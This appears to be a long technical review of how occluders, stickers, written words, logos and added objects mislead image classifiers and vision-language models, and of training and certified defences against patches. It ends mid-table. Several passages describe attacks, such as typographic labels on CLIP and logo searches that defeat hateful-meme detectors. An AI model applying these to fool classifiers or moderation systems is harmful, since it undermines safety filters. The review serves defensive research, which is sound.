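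The Stickers distortion pastes 16×16-pixel squares from other ImageNet photographs at random positions. On average, they hide 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest. Geometric Shapes hides almost the same amount, 62% to 93%, so comparing the two roughly shows how much the added content matters. EVA-G scores 28 points lower with stickers than with shapes, and ViT-H 40 points lower, while the average person scores only 5 points lower. This fits the earlier evidence on distraction, because the stickers contain fur, wheels and other features of real classes. But stickers and shapes also differ in outline and colour, and BEiT-v2-L, another transformer, shows the opposite pattern, scoring 43.8% with stickers but only 11.8% with shapes.

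Training on web data does not explain which models do well on Stickers. ViT-H, trained on two billion captioned images, scored below the average person, as did the largest CNN trained on captions, at 20.8%. EVA-G and BEiT-v2-L were trained to fill in missing parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for their success. GPT-4o scored 36.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 38.1%, slightly above the best person.

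Low scores could mean that the stickers covered the information needed to classify the images. To test this, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on more than 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on Stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, while its accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. An ideal observer could therefore classify at least two thirds of the sticker images correctly. The exact gain is uncertain, because the paper's results for each distortion strength average 45.4% before the extra training and 61.0% after it. In those results, the retrained model scored only 14.3% at the highest strength.

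EVA-G beat the best person on Stickers by almost 18 points. Only about six people saw each distortion, but each labelled 300 images distorted that way, so the gap is too large to be chance. On IRUO, the benchmark of real occluders, people were instead slightly ahead of the best model.

However, a model can beat people at naming the class without recognising more of the object. Li and colleagues think that the best models probably use the background that shows between the stickers. This is plausible because networks in the earlier background tests could often name the class from a picture with the object removed. But stickers land on the background as often as on the object, so some of the evidence may still come from fragments of the object. Painting the whole object grey before adding the stickers would be a useful control, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this. If EVA-G still scored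 close to 53% on those images, it would hardly be using the object at all.

They did check whether models and people fail on the same images, using a measure called error consistency:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a model is right on 53% of the images and a person on 36%. By chance they would agree on 0.53 × 0.36 + 0.47 × 0.64, or about 49%. If they agree on 64%, κ is about 0.29, where 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same images. Across the benchmark, κ stayed below about 0.45, so even models with human-level accuracy made many errors that people did not. This supports the idea that models and people use different evidence, but doesn't show that the models use the background.

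### Covered vehicles and the effect of fine-tuning

CLIP models can classify pictures without any training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user types the class names, and the model turns the picture and each name into a list of numbers, then picks the name whose list is closest to the picture's. This is useful for subjects with few labelled photographs, such as the 18 types of military vehicle that van Woerden and colleagues covered with grey.

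Their comparison of CNNs and transformers also shows an effect of tile size. The three models have similar numbers of parameters. Averaged over five kinds of occluder and all coverage levels, the CNN kept 48.4% of its clean accuracy, a transformer with 32-pixel tiles 57.8%, and one with 16-pixel tiles 61.7%. Smaller tiles helped most with fine occluders. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel tiles raised the share of clean accuracy kept from 50.2% to 60.0% under "snow" and from 45.9% to 54.7% under thin streaks of "rain". Behind six broad bars, the transformer with larger tiles did better, at 60.6% against 54.5%.

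Heat maps from the transformer with 16-pixel tiles suggest why rain is so harmful. When rain covered 20% of the picture, the most influential regions were already shifting from the vehicle to the background, and at 70% most of them were off the vehicle. When grey slid across the picture from one side, the most influential regions stayed on the visible part of the vehicle.

Larger models kept more of their accuracy. In a newer family called PE-Core, the average share kept rose from 56.0% for the smallest model to 76.6% for the largest, which has about 20 times as many parameters. Van Woerden and colleagues also credit better training, because a PE-Core model kept 71.8% while an older model of similar size kept 65.1%. But that PE-Core model used images 336 pixels wide, while the older model used images 224 pixels wide. The larger PE-Core models also use larger images than the smaller ones,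 so the separate effects of size, training and resolution are unclear. Even the largest model kept only about 70% of its accuracy under rain and snow.

Van Woerden and colleagues then trained one of the older models on 16 photographs of each vehicle, adjusting either a final classification layer alone or the whole network. They call the result a trade-off because training raised accuracy on clean images but lowered the share of that accuracy the model kept under snow. Multiplying the two figures gives the average accuracy under snow, which looks less worrying.

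| Training on the vehicles | Clean accuracy | Share kept under snow | Average accuracy under snow | Average accuracy, all five occluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 36.2% |
| Final layer only | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 48.5% |
| Whole network | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 58.7% |

Training the whole network raised accuracy on clean pictures and under occlusion. The fully trained network lost a larger share of its accuracy under occlusion, mainly because it started from a higher accuracy. Training only the final layer brought no average gain under snow and lowered accuracy at moderate coverage. With snow covering 30% of the picture, this model scored 43.1%, compared with 49.1% for the untrained one. The test set has roughly 540 pictures, so the gap is about 32 pictures from a single run.

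All of these occluders are plain grey, so the experiment measures the effect on these models of hiding part of an image, but not of adding content such as writing.

### Written words and logos

In zero-shot classification, a model trained on captions can treat a class name written in an image as evidence for that class, a weakness that a classifier trained only on numbered classes need not have. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a brand on a box or the name over a shop. Reading those words helps the model match pictures with captions, so training rewards it.

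A small change in CLIP's similarity scores can change its classification. CLIP measures how closely a picture matches each class name, on a scale from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by about 100 to get a logit. Suppose, using invented scores, that a photograph of an apple scores 0.26 for "apple" and 0.22 for "iPod". The logits are 26 and 22, so "apple" wins with a probability of 98%. If a written label raises the "iPod" score by 0.08, to 0.30, "iPod" wins with the same probability, even though the whole apple is still visible. In a well-known experiment from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. Unlike the toaster patch, the label needed no optimisation, only a guess at which classes were on the list.

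Logos can work in a similar way without spelling out the class. In *SLANT*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024) collected about 87,000 logo images from a set of captioned web pictures. For each target class, they pasted every logo into the top left corner of test pictures and counted how often the model then answered with that class. They kept the 50 most effective logos and removed any that showed the target object.

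In one example, the logo of a migrant education organisation made a model classify a parking meter as a traffic light, probably because the logo is red, green and blue. The search also found misleading logos for "parachute", "iPod" and "starfish". These logos are the worst of 87,000 candidates, so they are weak evidence of what an average logo does. But an attacker could run the same search without knowing the model's internals.

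Qraitem and colleagues also tested three CLIP-based systems that detect hateful memes. As they pasted selected logos into more corners, the accuracy of two systems fell towards 50%, which is chance level, and those two caught almost none of the hateful memes. When another program found the logos and painted them black, much of the lost accuracy came back, although the same pixels of the meme were still hidden. The black boxes act like the grey control, and the recovery suggests that most of the damage came from the logos' content rather than from any meme text they hid.

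Models trained without captions can also have this weakness. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work in which both CLIP and ResNet-50 treated a Chinese watermark as a sign of the ImageNet class "carton". For ResNet-50, which was trained without captions, the watermark is an ordinary shortcut. A model trained on captions can also connect a word with its meaning, so a written class name may mislead it even if the word never appeared in training pictures of that class.

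Words written in a picture also affect newer models that write out their reasoning before answering. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Do Reasoning Vision-Language Models Inversely Scale in Test-Time Compute?*, tested four such open models, all from 2025. In the 2026 version of the paper, they wrote the names of one to four wrong classes into pictures from ImageNet-9, the nine-class collection used in the background tests. All four models became less accurate, whether their reasoning was short or long, and the reasoning grew only slightly longer. The paper presents this result as curves, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

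### Added objects in pictures for reasoning models

Most of the experiments by Bae and colleagues used objects instead of words. They used an image generator to add one to four objects to each of 4,050 ImageNet-9 photographs. Some objects suited the correct class, such as a birdcage in a picture of a bird. Others suited a different class, such as a birdcage in a picture of a vehicle. A third group, including umbrellas and suitcases, had no strong link to any class. People checked the images and replaced those in which an added object covered the target, so occlusion should have little effect on the results.

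Added objects associated with a wrong class lowered accuracy the most, unrelated objects lowered it less, and objects that fit the correct class had little effect. This is the pattern expected from shortcut learning. Longer reasoning chains were associated with lower accuracy, though this may be partly because harder images lead to longer chains. Telling the models to use more or less reasoning hardly changed their accuracy.

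Models were less accurate when more of their written reasoning was about the added objects. Accuracy was above 97% when fewer than 20% of the visual details in a chain of reasoning belonged to added objects, and close to zero when more than half did. To test whether the written details affected the answer, Bae and colleagues stopped the model from attending to them while it produced its final answer. Blocking details of the added objects raised accuracy, and blocking details of the target lowered it.

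In one case, a model correctly described a ray as a flat, disc-shaped creature with a tail and answered "fish". After Bae and colleagues added a tyre to the picture, the model called the ray a sea slug, treated the tyre as more prominent and answered "vehicle". Calling the ray a sea slug was a mistake, but the answer "vehicle" is partly a problem with the question, which asked for the class of "the main object". When an added object is large enough, it is debatable which object is the main one, as with the dog pasted next to a cat.

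Bae and colleagues measured the effect of distractor size by pasting in cut-out objects 25%, 35% or 45% as wide as the picture, avoiding the target where possible. They also used Waterbirds, which tests whether a model can tell waterbirds from landbirds on backgrounds that either match the bird's usual habitat or don't. The table gives accuracy.

| Model | Small added object | Large added object | Bird on matching background | Bird on misleading background |
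|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 96.1% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 76.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 96.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S1-mini | 94.4% | 90.9% | 93.2% | 56.7% |
| R1-OneVision-7B | 92.9% | 88.3% | 93.9% | 63.0% |

Enlarging the added object lowered accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, but a misleading background lowered it by 14 to 37. The bird task is harder, since waterbirds and landbirds look much more alike than dogs and vehicles do, and habitat is a reasonable clue to the kind of bird. Telling the models to reason from the bird's own features raised accuracy on misleading backgrounds by only 2 to 4 points.

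Bae and colleagues found similar trends in Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. It was also less accurate with a high reasoning budget than with a low one.

### A small icon in the corner

The added objects in those tests were much larger than a typical emoji. Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RECAP*, tested a case closer to an emoji on the wall behind a sign. They pasted one of 50 icons unrelated to the question, at 40×40 pixels, into a random corner of each picture, where it covered nothing the model needed.

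Kang and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025, on HallusionBench, a set of questions designed to reveal answers that the picture does not support. Each version had been trained with a different reinforcement learning method, one of which, RECAP, is the researchers' own. For comparison, the table also shows accuracy when they replaced a random 30% of the picture's tiles with grey.

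| Training method | Unaltered picture | Icon in a corner | 30% of tiles grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.8% | 58.9% | 52.1% |
| VPPO | 64.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| RECAP | 66.6% | 63.2% | 59.0% |

The icon lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 points, more than a third of the loss from greying out 30% of the picture. That is a large drop for a small, irrelevant addition, which would cover about 3% of a 224-by-224-pixel picture and less of a larger one. With the icon, GRPO's accuracy also fell well below the 95% confidence interval for the unaltered pictures (62.0% to 63.5%).

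This result doesn't measure how an emoji would affect a sign classifier. Many HallusionBench questions require several steps of reasoning, and the model already got more than a third of the questions wrong, so its margins were probably small. The experiment also didn't test a plain grey square in the corner, so it is unclear whether the icon's content mattered or just the presence of something new.

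Kang and colleagues also found that about 15% of RECAP's remaining errors on HallusionBench involved pictures with a conspicuous but irrelevant object, such as a clock when the question was about the number of tables. RECAP teaches the model to look back at the picture while it reasons, which doesn't help if the model looks at the wrong object.

### Scores from 2026

The most recent occlusion scores for commercial models come from tests on satellite images. In *RRS-10K*, Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) masked random parts of pictures of military sites and asked models questions about the pictures. Gemini 3 Flash answered 83.2% correctly, GPT-4o 81.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 70.1% and GPT-5.4 61.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, scored 77.4%.

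These scores cover only the masked pictures, so they do not show how much the masks reduced accuracy. A model that is bad at reading satellite images would score poorly with or without masks. The questions also differ in difficulty from the rest of the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 71.4% over all tasks, 12 points below its score on masked pictures. So although GPT-5.4 scored 20 points below the much older GPT-4o, this is only weak evidence that newer models handle occlusion worse.

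## Which training methods and designs make classifiers less sensitive?

Training on damaged pictures can help, as ViT-H's large gain on the LAION-C stickers showed. But that test used the same distortions as the training, and no training set can include every possible occluder. A training method is most useful if its gains carry over to occluders absent from the training data. Each method also implies a choice about how much of an object's surroundings the classifier may use, even if its designers never state it.

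### Covering parts of the training pictures

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, covered one randomly placed square of every training picture with a uniform colour, choosing a new position each time the picture was used. The label stays the same, so the network must learn to use whatever is still visible to keep its error low. An early version covered the parts of the picture that had activated the network most strongly, often heads, legs or wheels, but random squares worked just as well and were simpler.

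On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel pictures in 10 classes, Cutout lowered ResNet-18's error from 4.72% to 3.99%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, it lowered the error from 22.46% to 21.96%. The best masked square was 16 pixels wide for CIFAR-10 but only 8 for CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor suggest that fine distinctions depend more on small details and less on context. If so, Cutout needs care with traffic signs, because a large square can hide the only digit that separates two classes, and the classifier is then trained on a label that the picture no longer supports.

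These gains were measured on intact pictures, so they are only indirect evidence about covered ones. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) tested on both intact and covered pictures. It divided each training picture into a grid and hid each cell with a probability of one half, which left scattered gaps instead of a single square one. For classification, it used the intact picture about half of the time, because the network must also train on all the parts together.

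Hide-and-Seek fills the cells it hides in training images with the average colour of the training set. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so an average-coloured area produces the filter's average response. This is meant to keep the network's activity similar in training, when cells are hidden, and in use, when they are not. Hide-and-Seek raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.15% to 77.20%. On 200 partly occluded pictures, it raised AlexNet's accuracy by 3%, or about six pictures, which is too few to measure the benefit well.

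In *Occlusions for Effective Data Augmentation in Image Classification*, Fong and Vedaldi (2019) argued that no one had yet shown that covering parts of training images improves classification on large datasets. They improved classification on ImageNet with high-capacity networks such as ResNet-50 by including several versions of each image in the same training step.

Covering the object during training can also make a network rely more on the surroundings. In one of Singh and colleagues' failure cases, the network was supposed to locate a fence but also highlighted parts of the house beside it. Houses and fences often appear together, so when the fence was hidden in training, the house was the best remaining clue. DeVries and Taylor saw greater use of context as an advantage of Cutout. It may help when an object is mostly hidden, but it is a weakness when the surroundings change.

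### CutMix and its area rule

Cutout wastes the pixels it covers. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, filled the hole with a piece of another training picture instead, and mixed the two labels in proportion to area. If *a* is the share of the picture that the piece covers, the new label is

y′ = (1 − a) × y_A + a × y_B

Suppose a 112×112 piece of a cat picture goes into a 224×224 picture of a dog. The piece covers 25% of the area, so the label becomes 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. The training loss is then

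L = −0.75 × ln p(dog) − 0.25 × ln p(cat)

The loss is lowest, at 0.56, when the network gives exactly those two probabilities. A network that gives "dog" 99% and "cat" 1% has a loss of 1.16, so training penalises it for ignoring the piece.

Taken literally, the rule teaches a network to weight foreign content by its area, which could be useful when the addition is small. A network that had learned the rule perfectly would give a patch covering 2% of the picture only 2% of the probability, and would keep its original top answer for any patch smaller than half the picture. The toaster patch succeeded because it had far more influence than its area would justify.

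CutMix's rule of mixing labels by area fits an emoji on a sign less well, because every pasted piece comes from a labelled picture. The network is never trained on added content that belongs to no class and should not affect the label. The rule also ignores how much of each object is visible. If the piece from the cat picture contains only grass, the label is still 25% cat. If the piece hides the whole dog, the label is still 75% dog, and the network can predict that part only from the dog's surroundings, so CutMix trains it to treat them as evidence of a dog.

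Yun and colleagues compared several ways of labeling CutMix images on CIFAR-100. Without CutMix, a large CNN had an error of 16.45%. The error fell to 14.47% when the label was split in proportion to each picture's area, to 15.17% when it was split equally, and to 15.89% when the picture with the larger share got the whole label. The last rule comes closest to training the network to ignore a small addition, and it helped least. But the researchers tested the networks on intact pictures, which had no additions to ignore.

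They tested occlusion separately, on ImageNet, by blanking either the centre of each picture or everything outside the centre. Networks trained with Cutout or CutMix made far fewer errors than an ordinary one, while Mixup, which blends two whole pictures, helped only slightly. CutMix did almost as well as Cutout, although its training images had no blank regions. Because blank regions contain no distracting content, this test doesn't measure robustness to added distractors.

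### Which gains carry over to other occluders?

The IRUO benchmark can also test classifiers on several unfamiliar occluders. Kassaw and colleagues trained ResNeXt-50 on unoccluded IRUO pictures, with or without one of three methods. Deep Feature Augmentation, the only one of the three designed for occlusion, records how covering an object changes a network's internal features and applies similar changes during training. The table gives accuracy on fully visible objects and on objects that are more than half hidden.

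| What hides the object | Ordinary training | Mixup | CutMix | Deep Feature Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.1% | 79.3% | 78.5% | 78.1% |
| Real occluders | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.0% | 47.9% |
| White boxes | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 51.9% |
| Noise boxes | 51.4% | 52.8% | 55.0% | 48.9% |
| Textured boxes | 26.7% | 35.7% | 48.4% | 18.8% |
| Pasted objects | 51.0% | 52.3% | 54.5% | 48.2% |

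CutMix adds almost 22 points with textured boxes and 3.5 with pasted objects, so area labels did not make this network more easily distracted by pasted content. But CutMix brings no gain with real occluders, and the network keeps about 61% of its unoccluded accuracy with or without it when a real object hides more than half of the target. CutMix probably helps more with textured boxes than with real occluders because the boxes resemble its training images, which also contain rectangles of foreign content with abrupt edges.

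CutMix made little difference to the transformers under real occlusion. With more than half of the object hidden, DeiT's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.7% and Swin's from 59.4% to 58.1%. Deep Feature Augmentation did better in its original paper than in the tests by Kassaw and colleagues. They suggest this may be because the original tests used the same artificial occluders as the training, while theirs did not.

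Lee, Bargal and colleagues (2023), in *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing*, found a small gain on real objects. Their method divides a picture into a 7×7 grid, replaces random cells with cells from another picture, and mixes the two pictures' labels in proportion to their area. They had observed that Swin could ignore the foreign cells, and they wanted to give ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, the same ability.

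On test pictures with cells replaced in the same way, ConvNeXt caught up with an ordinary Swin. The correct answer was always the original picture's label, so the area rule had not stopped ConvNeXt from choosing it. The gains were much smaller with unfamiliar occluders. With cut-out objects pasted over 10–30% of the picture, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 48.9%. In photographs of household objects behind painted blocks and cardboard, the right class was among the top five answers 42.6% of the time, up from 40.4%, a difference of about 11 pictures out of roughly 500. Swin improved little with Patch Mixing, which suggests that the method mostly teaches CNNs something that transformers already do.

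Mixing training images helps somewhat more against broader changes to pictures. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) found that, of the training methods compared, only CutMix and Mixup improved accuracy on all three types of alteration held back from training, and Mixup helped most. AugMix greatly improved accuracy with low-contrast triangles but did not help with PerspectiveComposition, a very different alteration. Mixup did little for blanked regions in Yun and colleagues' test, but it can be the better choice for other kinds of damage.

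Training on occluded images helps only to a limited extent, even when the occluder is of a type seen in training. In the 2026 tests of OASIC, training on images of cars behind foliage helped far less than greying out the occluder and choosing a suitable model.

### Learning to fill in missing tiles

Researchers can also train a network on incomplete pictures before giving it any labels. A masked autoencoder divides a picture into tiles and hides most of them, often three quarters. An encoder, usually a vision transformer, processes the visible tiles, and a second network, the decoder, uses the encoder's output to predict the hidden ones. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the original. Researchers then discard the decoder and train the encoder to classify.

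Training an encoder to fill in hidden tiles should help with lost information, because the encoder has to represent an object from a few fragments. It is less obvious why it should help with distraction, because the hidden tiles are absent and the encoder isn't trained to ignore a leaf or an emoji in their place. Filling in tiles also rewards the use of context. A strip of road helps predict the missing wheels above it, so this training doesn't push the encoder to separate a car from its surroundings.

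The strongest evidence that pretraining a model to fill in missing image tiles helps comes from the 2025 LAION-C tests. EVA-G and BEiT-v2-L, both pretrained this way, did far better on Stickers than the caption-trained ViT-H. But BEiT-v2-L did poorly with geometric shapes, and the models also differed in training data and other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this pretraining. A fair test would train the same transformer with and without it, then compare the two versions on pictures covered with plain and distracting occluders.

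*Masked Autoencoders are Robust Data Augmentors* (2022) instead used a masked autoencoder to reconstruct training pictures from some of their regions, then trained a separate classifier on the reconstructions. That classifier had the lowest error of the three compared when the researchers blanked everything outside a central square. The result supports training on reconstructed pictures, but it is only indirect evidence about a classifier that has itself learned to fill in tiles. Blanking the border also removes more of the background than of a centred object.

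### Assigning each position to the object or to an occluder

CompositionalNet builds a model of occlusion into the classifier itself. It begins with an ordinary CNN, which turns the picture into a grid of feature lists. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* replaces the usual last layer with a part-based model that works in four steps:

1. It compares the features at each position with a dictionary of common patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable parts, such as a tyre.
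2. For each class and viewpoint, it computes how well these patterns match the parts expected at that position. This is the object score, E.
3. It computes an occluder score, O, from patterns found in natural pictures that contain none of the classes. These patterns may appear anywhere, because an occluder has no fixed layout.
4. At each position it keeps the higher of the two scores, then adds the results over the whole grid.

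The total for a class y seen from viewpoint v is

s(y, v) = Σ max(E(y, v), O)

where the sum runs over all positions. The best viewpoint gives the score for the class.

The occluder score sets a minimum for each class's score at each position. Suppose a picture of a car has three positions, and a tree hides the third. "Car" scores 6, 5 and −8, and "bus" scores 3, 4 and −1. "Bus" scores higher at the third position because the tree fits a bus less badly than a car. Adding the scores gives 3 for "car" and 6 for "bus", so the classifier picks the wrong class. If the occluder score is 1 everywhere, the third position counts as 1 for both classes, and "car" wins by 12 to 8.

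The method can fail in the same example if the third position contains something that looks like part of a bus and scores 6 for that class. The floor then no longer removes it, and "bus" wins by 13 to 12. CompositionalNet can discard something that fits none of the classes, but a designed patch or a real object from another class may be mistaken for part of the object.

In early tests on vehicles behind pasted occluders and real obstacles, CompositionalNet was far more accurate than standard CNNs, even without occluded images in training. Training on occluded images improved its accuracy further. It could also locate the occluders, although its training labels gave only the object's class. The longer version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* reported gains when the model was built on each of three different CNNs. It found that the best results came from combining the ability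 to discard occluders with features that change little when something covers the object.

The ranking reversed in IRUO, where CompositionalNet scored below even VGG16, an older and much simpler CNN. It trailed VGG16 by 8.8 points on unoccluded images and by 10.9 when more than half of the object was hidden, so most of the gap was present without occlusion.

Kassaw and colleagues suspect that CompositionalNet suits simpler datasets, and its design is consistent with this. The part-based layer represents each viewpoint of an object as certain parts in certain places. This works well for a bus, whose wheels and windows keep their arrangement, but less well for a cat, which can curl up or stretch out. IRUO also includes animals hidden behind others of the same kind. The parts of the animal in front match the object model, so the network is unlikely to use the occluder model for it. Neither explanation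 has been tested directly, and the two benchmarks also differ in training details.

### Training against the most harmful rectangle

Random covering rarely finds a classifier's weakest spot. Adversarial training searches for it and then trains the network on what the search finds. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, did this with rectangles. In the notation used earlier for an altered image x′, their objective is

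minimise over θ: E[ max over (m, p) of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, m for the position of a fixed-size rectangle, p for its content, and L for the training loss. The inner part searches for the rectangle that most increases the current network's loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

Optimising a rectangle's content at every possible position would take too long, so Wu and colleagues chose the position first. They moved a plain grey rectangle across the picture, kept the position with the highest loss, and optimised the content only there. A faster version used the gradient of the loss to choose 10 candidate positions on signs, or 30 on faces, and tried the grey rectangle only at those. Training on the resulting images addresses both causes of failure, because the rectangle covers the area where hiding does most harm and its content adds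 distraction.

The researchers tested this on 16 types of American traffic sign with LISA-CNN, the fragile network described earlier, and on the faces of ten people. The training rectangles covered about 5% of each sign picture and 10% of each face picture. For the test, they added designed patches of various sizes at random positions.

| Share of the picture covered by the patch | Signs, ordinary training | Signs, rectangle training | Faces, ordinary training | Faces, rectangle training |
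|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 94.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 90.7% | 80.7% | 98.7% |
| 10% | 58.6% | 88.4% | 41.2% | 97.8% |
| 15% | 40.7% | 81.8% | 19.4% | 97.2% |
| 20% | 33.1% | 72.3% | 9.8% | 81.2% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 58.7% | 5.8% | 24.2% |

Training with rectangles also protects against patches somewhat larger than those rectangles, but the protection fails for still larger patches, and for faces it fails abruptly. Training with a square of about the same area gave 63.2% accuracy on faces at 20% coverage and 44.1% at 25%, so the shape of the rectangle also matters.

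Rectangle training also helped against other shapes. Eykholt and colleagues' attack on stop signs uses several small stickers instead of one rectangle. On 40 stop signs, it reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 25%. Rectangle training raised this to 90.5% with the thorough search and 84% with the faster one, while adversarial training against faint changes to the whole picture reached only 42.5%. On faces, adversarial training of that kind was worse than no defense against small patches, with 48.3% accuracy at 5% coverage compared with 80.7% for the undefended network.

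The thorough search also reduced accuracy on unaltered signs of all types more than the faster search did, from 98.7% to 92.5% rather than to 95.8%. The drop to 92.5% is about 71 more errors among 1,148 pictures. Accuracy on unaltered faces barely fell, perhaps because ten people are easier to tell apart from a partial view than two speed limit signs are.

Part of the accuracy lost on signs may come from rectangles that remove the information needed to identify the sign. In the earlier example, the 3 on a 30 sign would fill a box of 7×10 pixels at the resolution that Wu and colleagues used. Their 7×7 rectangle can hide 70% of that box, yet training still rewards only the answer "30", even if the rectangle's content turns the 3 into an 8. This is the fixed-patch rule, which makes no exception for patches that change the correct label and does not distinguish between the sign and its surroundings.

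All the attacks in these tests were digital, and their content was designed to cause errors. It is uncertain how well a network trained this way would cope with real leaves or ordinary stickers, although the search with grey rectangles should help when a sticker covers the deciding digit.

### Marking what is irrelevant

Instead of covering pictures at random or in the worst place, a person can mark the pixels that should not matter and train the network to disregard them. Ross and colleagues proposed one way of doing this in 2017. Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

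total loss = L(f(x), y) + λ × Σ mᵢ × gᵢ²

The mask mᵢ is 1 for each pixel marked as irrelevant, gᵢ measures how strongly the network's output responds to a slight change in that pixel, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network can lower its total loss by responding less to the marked area. But the penalty has the same weakness as saliency maps, because a network could have a gradient near zero on the pole of a sign and still change its answer when someone puts an emoji there.

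Heo and colleagues (2023) addressed this by changing the marked pixels during training and requiring the network to stay correct. Their method tests larger changes directly, but only within the range covered in training. Both methods need someone to draw the masks and thereby decide what counts as evidence. Masking everything around the object, for example, enforces the object-only rule. Evidence Reset, Wang and Lu's correction, also depends on a mask but leaves the trained classifier unchanged.

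Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained a network to draw the mask itself. The first network gives every pixel a value M between 0 and 1. The method then mixes the picture with random noise that has the same average and spread of pixel values:

x_masked = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ noise

ResNet-18 classifies both the masked and the original picture. The training loss has five equally weighted terms. Two measure classification errors on the masked and original pictures, and a third keeps ResNet-18's features similar for both. The fourth makes the mask smooth, and the fifth pushes the mask's values towards 0 or 1 and limits how much of the picture the mask keeps.

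That last term makes the network discard the background. When Formby and colleagues removed it, the mask kept nearly the whole picture, because more pixels generally made classification easier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on masked pictures was 74.9% without the term and 67.2% with it.

The researchers then cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and placed each on one of ten new backgrounds, such as a desert, a beach or a city.

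| Test pictures | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New method, original picture | New method, masked picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| Objects on replaced backgrounds | 57.2% | 57.3% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% |

Masking gains 2.7 points on replaced backgrounds and loses 2.2 on ordinary pictures. The gain comes from hiding part of the background before classification. As the middle column shows, the jointly trained classifier does no better on replaced backgrounds than an ordinary ResNet-18 when it sees the whole picture, so it has not learned to ignore them. On ImageNet-A, the mask makes almost no difference, whereas Janouskova and colleagues gained almost 20 points there by cropping around the object, using a stronger classifier and a separate detector.

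The mask also depends on the kind of image. In ultrasound scans, removing the black border was often enough to meet the limit on kept pixels, so the mask could keep most of the scan. Formby and colleagues expect the method to work better for distinct objects than for classes defined by texture or diffuse patterns. They did not test stickers or occluders. A mask network not trained on signs with emojis might remove an emoji along with the background or keep it as part of the sign.

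## Can robustness to every patch of a given size be guaranteed?

Wu and colleagues' rectangle training comes with no proof of robustness, so a better search might still find a patch that works. Other defences have failed in this way. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes one that was the best available for ImageNet until other researchers designed an attack that cut its accuracy to 14%. Certified defences try to rule this out by proving that no patch within stated limits can succeed.

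A certificate guarantees a correct answer for one labelled photograph, wherever someone puts a square patch of the stated size and whatever the patch contains. It covers an emoji, a leaf or an optimised pattern, as long as it fits inside the square. The guarantee holds even if an attacker knows every detail of the classifier and the defence.

### Voting over strips

Levine and Feizi keep one narrow vertical strip of the image, blank out the rest and let a network classify what is left. They repeat this for every position of the strip, wrapping around at the edge of the image, and return the class with the most votes. In the simplest version, each strip casts one vote. (In their own version, a strip can also abstain or vote for several classes.)

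Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, each strip is b = 19 pixels wide and the patch is s = 32 pixels wide. There are 224 strips, one starting at each column. A strip contains part of the patch only if it starts at one of the patch's 32 columns or one of the 18 columns before them. The patch can therefore change at most

s + b − 1 = 50 votes

The other 174 strips contain no patch pixels, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the true class to its strongest rival, which shrinks the lead by 100, so any lead above 100 is safe. If the true class has 170 votes and the runner-up has 40, the patch can reduce the result to no worse than 120 against 90. With 150 votes against 60, the image gets no certificate, although possibly no real patch could change enough votes.

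Each strip counts as only one vote, no matter how strong the pattern inside it is, so a few extreme values cannot outweigh the rest of the object as they can with average pooling.

The drawback of strip voting is that each vote uses only 8.5% of the image. Levine and Feizi also tried small square blocks instead of strips. A 19×19 block would touch the patch in only 5% of its possible positions, compared with 22% for a strip, but it shows far less of the object. In tests on small images, strips gave the higher certified accuracy. On ImageNet, strip voting had a clean accuracy of 44.6% and a certified accuracy of 13.9% against a 42×42-pixel patch.

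Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, improved both figures by using a vision transformer to classify the strips. A strip 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the 14 columns of tiles, and a transformer can skip the blank tiles, so it processes 28 or 42 tiles instead of 196. Attention can also combine distant parts of the strip from the first layer. The table gives ImageNet results for 32×32-pixel patches, which cover about 2% of the image.

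| Network that classifies the strips | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|
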